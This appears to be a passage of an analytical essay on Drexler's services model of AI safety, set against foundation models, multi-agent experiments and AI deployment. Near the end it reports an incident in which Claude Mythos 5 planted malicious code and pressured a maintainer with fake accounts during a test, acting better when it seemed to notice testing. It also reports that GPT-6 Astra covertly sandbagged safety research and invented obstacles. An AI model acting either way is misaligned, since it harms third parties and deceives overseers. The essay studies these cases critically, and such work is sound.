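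Drexler's report discusses the same example, taken from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had warned that a superintelligent system with this task might steal resources, cover the biosphere with robotic laboratories or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler doubts that developers would ever treat cancer research as one task. Even a single new therapy involves developing concepts, running experiments, analysing data and choosing between proposals, and different services could do each of these. Law and institutional rules already require human oversight of clinical work and experiments on living subjects, so he counts oversight as part of the task. AI could make oversight easier by describing each proposal's likely effects on people and pointing out what most needs human attention.

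This is a convincing account of how a hospital or a drug company would use AI, but Wei Dai's objection is about a different kind of user. Drexler acknowledges this when he concludes that, if safety costs little, unsafe development is best seen as a "bad-actor risk". His answer then depends on how much safety costs and on who has the technology.

Peter McCluskey, who blogs at Bayesian Investor, considered both in *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019). He thought human checks on each subtask would delay a cure by hours to months compared with an agent, and that most people would accept this. He could not think of a realistic case where the delay would give people a strong reason to prefer an agent, but found the cancer example "close enough to be unsettling".

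His estimate looks less reassuring once AI speeds up everything else. Three months of checks add 2.5% to a ten-year research programme. If AI cuts the rest of the work to three months, the same checks double the total time. This is Gwern's bottleneck, though an agent would face some delays too. For example, doctors have to follow patients for years to learn whether a treatment keeps them alive.

McCluskey was more worried about who would build powerful AI first. Drexler's model relies on fairly responsible organisations developing comprehensive services well before anyone else can build equally powerful AI. McCluskey found this plausible but called it one of the weakest parts of the analysis. He expected companies like Google or OpenAI to be satisfied enough with the rapid progress from services that moderate concern about risk would keep them from building agents, but a poorly funded startup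 or a lone hacker might be more willing to gamble. Drexler's estimate that supercomputers already matched the brain's raw computing power made this worse, because many groups might then have enough hardware. McCluskey hoped that powerful AI would need too many different components for a small group to manage, but he did not like relying on that. He was about 50% confident that Drexler's approach and a normal degree of vigilance would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe.

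### Will protective services arrive too late?

Services could also do harm without anyone building an agent. Alexander's review describes Paul Christiano's concern that AI will naturally be better at pursuing measurable aims than good but vague ones. Christiano was then a researcher at OpenAI. A company can count clicks or profits and train a system to increase them. It is much harder to train a system to give readers something valuable or to make a corporation behave responsibly. AI could therefore strengthen some of society's worst tendencies while doing much less for people who only want to live well.

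Alexander says that Drexler does not discuss this specific concern, though the report comes close to it. Drexler compares competing AI systems to news that spreads whether or not it is true, and food that stimulates the appetite whether or not it is healthy. He proposes training AI to predict human approval, using news, history, fiction, law and moral philosophy, and inviting the public to look for cases that fool it. This would turn a vague aim into something a system can learn. But he expects it to work much better for self-driving cars than for the decisions Christiano is worried about, which have broad effects on human affairs. Drexler says the criteria for those decisions may be intractable.

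Wei Dai's other objection concerns the timing of this imbalance. He was particularly worried about what he calls human safety problems, in which people's values and judgment fail as AI rapidly changes the world. Shah was optimistic that services could help, for example by predicting how disruptive a new technology would be or pointing out people's blind spots. Wei Dai asked how anyone would build such services, since history contains few examples to train on and a narrow system could easily miss the consequences of something new. A general reasoner might do better, but by the time one existed, AI would already have produced many dangerous technologies. Shah had no detailed answer, but he expected AI to manage increasingly complex tasks as people found ways to break them into simpler ones.

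Wei Dai replied that protective services might then appear only after many simpler services, or not at all, and that restricting access to the simpler ones in the meantime would be hard. In the cancer case, a service that designs molecules could come early, because a laboratory can test whether a molecule binds to its target. The same service could help design a poison. There is no comparable test for a service that judges whether society can cope with such tools, so developers would probably need much longer to make a good one. Shah said that the point seemed right and that he did not think anyone was arguing against it.

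## What later AI systems show about the two disputes

Drexler's report came out a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, a language model trained only to predict text. GPT-2's successors are foundation models, which developers adapt to many tasks.

### One model for many tasks

Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that foundation models had made the picture he took from CAIS outdated. In that picture, developers train a new system for each task, starting with whatever is cheapest to automate, and automation spreads gradually through the economy. Training a new system for each task is reasonable while training takes little compute, but very wasteful if a system needs something like 10²⁵ arithmetic operations before it does the job well.

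In Barnett's example, automating one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. A general model costs $999 billion, and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. The two methods cost the same for one task, but for ten tasks, separate training costs $10 trillion and the general model costs $1.009 trillion (999 billion + 10 × 1 billion). Barnett invented these figures, and the real saving depends on how much of what a system must learn is shared across tasks.

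The example also implies that almost nothing gets automated until somebody has spent the $999 billion, after which almost everything becomes affordable to automate at once. Barnett softened this by noting that generality comes in degrees. He guessed that a model able to automate nearly all human work would need between 10⁵ and 10¹⁰ times the training computation of one that could automate a few valuable tasks. He also expected only a few firms to survive at the frontier, because a developer whose models used a hundredth of the leader's computation would have practically no customers.

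Barnett's argument weakens Drexler's economic claims more than his account of safety. Drexler had already praised a translation model that served twelve language pairs, and had insisted that a system with a narrow task can have very broad knowledge. Barnett also expects some specialisation to survive, since general models cost more to run. A translator needs far less computation than an AI chief executive, so developers will want to compress it. But Ngo and Shah were right to expect shared training to beat separate training.

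### Do copies count as many AIs?

Barnett credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system that acts as a unit. A commenter under his post thought this was backwards, because copies of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, have the same memories and largely the same values, and form no factions. The commenter argued that nobody had ever doubted that an AGI could copy itself, so in the sense that matters the world had only a handful of AIs, made by three big laboratories. Barnett replied that GPT-4 was general but did not act as a unified agent. Its copies did not plot together towards long-term goals, and what each one valued depended partly on its prompt. The commenter answered that OpenAI sold GPT-4 as a service for business reasons, and that the technology was heading towards agents.

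They were partly counting different things: shared long-term goals, which matter for a takeover, and shared mistakes, which matter for Drexler's plan to have one service criticise another. If a critic misses one dangerous plan in ten, two critics that fail independently will both miss only one in a hundred, but two copies that fail on the same plans will still miss one in ten. Another commenter worried about shared failures in armies run by AI, where redundancy would prevent a coup only if the systems did not all fail together. A third had noticed that GPT-4 could often recognise its own rule-breaking output in a fresh session, without the prompt that had caused it. Copies can therefore check each other to some extent, though a flaw in the underlying model may appear in every service built on it.

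In reply to Barnett's point about concentration, one reader remembered Drexler saying that the whole CAIS ecosystem could fit on one floor of DeepMind's building, so the model had never required many independent developers. Barnett accepted this and called foundation models an update to CAIS, not a refutation.

Drexler took a similar view when he looked back at his report in 2023. He thought the abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models were unlike anything he had foreseen. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but now saw one general technology providing many different services. He concluded that general abilities make it easier to fill narrow roles. He also admitted that language models had significantly weakened his argument that a unified agent hides impossible complexity, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had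 thought.

In his essays of 2025 and 2026, Drexler cites orchestrated systems, in which several components with different roles work on one job, as evidence for his side. This is a defensible reading of CAIS, but it shifts the dispute from whether developers would train separate systems, which was largely the question in 2019, to whether people who already have a general model should use it as one agent or divide the work among several.

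### One agent or a team?

Researchers have directly compared teams of agents with single agents, and the results depend heavily on what they hold constant. A team makes many more model calls than a single agent does, so it may perform better simply because it uses more computation.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same limit on "thinking tokens", the pieces of text that a model produces while reasoning. They tested four models and five kinds of team on questions that require several linked facts. In one kind of team, a planner split the question into steps and workers solved them in order. In another, two agents answered separately and criticised each other. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% correct and the best kind of team 38.8%. With 10,000, the averages were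 42.6% and 42.3%. Teams did clearly better on average only at 100 tokens, which was too few for any system to reason usefully.

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that members of a team pass on. The messages are computed from C, so they cannot contain more information about the answer:

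I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The proof is that anyone who has C could write the same messages and then answer as the team would, so the best use of C is at least as good as the best use of M.

The inequality expresses mathematically Ngo's complaint about dividing up the work of understanding an idea. But it assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of what it sees. When Tran and Kiela masked 70% of the context, or replaced 70% of it with random words, the step-by-step team did better than the single agent. The inequality also doesn't apply to a team whose members can find information that the single agent lacks.

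*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on tasks where agents use tools and react to the results. It covered 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. On financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and a team with a coordinator 63.1%. One agent in the team could read company filings while another studied regulation and a third looked at operations. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, the single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, the best team 34.6% and the worst 17.0%. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the material and craft the object, whereas a team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

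Using a team lowered performance by a relative 0.3% on average, but the results vary so much that this average is not very informative. The results support Shah's remark to Ngo that decomposability is the crux. They also fit his prediction that integrated systems would take over tasks as they improved, while structured ones handled the harder work. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded on about 45% of tasks. On software problems, where single agents averaged 52.2%, every kind of team did slightly or clearly worse. However, the software result comes from only 20 problems per combination, and the newest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind those of late 2026.

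The comparison also favored teams, because Kim and colleagues matched the number of reasoning rounds but the teams used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) audits nine studies and shows how much this kind of difference can matter. Of 123 cases in which a team beat a single answer, 53 showed no advantage over a model that answered several times and took a vote. Against repeated answers or baselines with matched budgets, teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate.

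In one of the audited studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a debate among five agents raised this to 71.5%. A majority vote among the five answers the agents gave before debating was more accurate, at 74.7%.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses a simple model to show how discussion can make a group less accurate. In each round, an agent with a wrong answer corrects it with probability a, and an agent with a right answer abandons it with probability b. If a share p of the agents start out right, the share changes by (1 − p)a − pb, which is negative whenever p is greater than a/(a + b). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, discussion lowers the accuracy of any group that starts above 75%. A group that starts at 80% gains 6 percentage points from corrections and loses 8 from agents abandoning right answers.

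The vote does not fully support either side of the dispute about copies. Voting improved the results of five runs of the same model, which could not have happened if the runs always made the same mistakes, so copies are at least partly independent. But the runs did better without talking to each other, which gives little support to the idea of a society of cooperating services.

A single agent can also get some of the benefits of dividing up work. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of skills can approximate a team's performance with far fewer tokens. This stops working well once the library grows past a certain size, mainly because the agent confuses similar skills. Arranging the skills in a hierarchy helps. The agent therefore contains something like Drexler's structure, but the parts are no longer separate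 systems that different people can test and control.

These experiments don't settle what Drexler and Shah originally disagreed about. Each team is one general model in several roles, so the experiments test modular use, not separately trained services. They also measure accuracy, whereas Drexler wanted separation partly for safety. If a team ties with a single agent, that favors Drexler, because people can inspect the team's messages without giving up performance. On financial analysis, performance would even improve. On the planning tasks, the best team would complete well over a third fewer tasks than a single agent, and a developer under competitive pressure would probably not accept that.

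The financial result also has a limitation, because dividing the labour still left one component in charge of the whole project. The best team had a coordinator that assigned the work and combined the findings. This coordinator is a small version of the overseer in Ngo's dilemma.

### Do services stay within their tasks?

In November 2025 Drexler argued that AI systems do not want anything, developing a theme from his report and his 2023 retrospective. Evolution selected animals for survival and reproduction, while developers select AI systems for performing tasks, so an AI need not have a drive to persist. Language models strengthened his case because they acquire enormous knowledge of the world without having to act in it or strive for anything.

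But Drexler conceded in 2023 that a language model can play the part of an AI that plans to conquer the world, and that a system doing so is in effect such an AI. What the system does then matters more than whether it really wants anything. Two findings from late 2026 bear on whether capable systems keep to the tasks people give them.

In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, about a cybersecurity test that went wrong in July. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

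This behaviour is best described as using harmful means to complete a bounded task. It can be explained without a goal that outlasted the test. It resembles Wei Dai's plan to cure cancer, where the deception is part of the plan and doesn't come from a lasting ambition of the planner. Drexler argues that bounded tasks give no reason to seek power. This works for a translator, because attacking somebody cannot improve a sentence. In a security test, however, attacking somebody might well help before time runs out.

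Drexler could fairly reply that this was not a properly bounded service, because the test ran with internet access and without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. The institute's follow-up is harder for him to answer. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often, but when they asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Drexler had proposed training AI to predict human approval and using the predictions as a guide. Here the model could make roughly the right prediction, but this did not stop it from attacking. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over fully to ordinary use.

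OpenAI described nearly the opposite failure in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026. Its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then tested it on matched coding tasks. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were framed as safety research and about 16% when they were framed as research to make AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap.

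This is neither a harmful means of completing the task nor good evidence of a lasting goal. The model was not cutting corners to finish the work, since it finished less of it. The drop coincided with ethical doubts about the research, and OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. A person could quietly do bad work because of such doubts without having any plan for the future.

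Still, the result counts against Drexler's idea that optimisation removes everything except what the task requires, because the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the process that was supposed to do this. OpenAI did not find the exact cause, so the training may have rewarded something that produced the behaviour as a side effect. Either way, the developers got a disposition they had not asked for, and it affected many separate tasks.

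Such a disposition also makes it less reassuring that work is divided among many copies. A company could use GPT-6 Astra for a hundred small services, each doing a short task without contact with the others. If all of them tended to do poor work on the same kind of research, the effect would look coordinated even though no copy had a plan. This is a plausible way for flaws in a base model to carry over to everything built on it, as Barnett had warned they might.

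### Are people leaving the loop?

Ngo expected companies to drop even their chief executives once AI made better decisions, while Drexler expected leaders to keep their authority. AI development is an early test of this disagreement because AI companies have the best systems and a strong reason to hurry.

The technology news site Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. DeepMind credited the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

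The 88% figure shows that people were still involved, but not how much they did. A person may count as involved whether they wrote half of a change or typed one sentence of guidance. This matters because, by Gwern's formula, if people account for only a twentieth of the time a change takes, faster AI can make the work up to twenty times faster, even with a human involved in every change. The figure also doesn't show whether the people involved would notice a bad decision, which was Ngo's real concern.

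In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International. By this he meant AI helping to build its successors. The October account had attributed progress to computing power and investment. Both can be right only if AI's help had become important without yet speeding up progress, or if things had changed quickly in the autumn.

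Both accounts describe the kind of improvement Drexler predicted, in which AI speeds up a research process that people still guide and no system rewrites itself. But Drexler considered human participation in basic research optional, so he would not expect the 88% to last. He was confident about the human role in strategic decisions, and a count of code changes provides almost no evidence about that.

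Drexler's view may be harder to defend for military decisions. A reader of his 2023 retrospective argued that a single system with the whole situation in view would observe, decide and act faster than a collection of services that had to consult each other, so every country would have to automate as much as its rivals. Another reader doubted that armed forces would accept a system that rewrote itself, because nobody could be sure that the weapon they received was the one they had tested. The first replied that self-modification was irrelevant because the advantage came from having everything in one place. The experiments with teams of agents give the first reader's argument some support on tasks that must be done in sequence, but less on tasks where several agents can gather information at once, which are also part of fighting a war.
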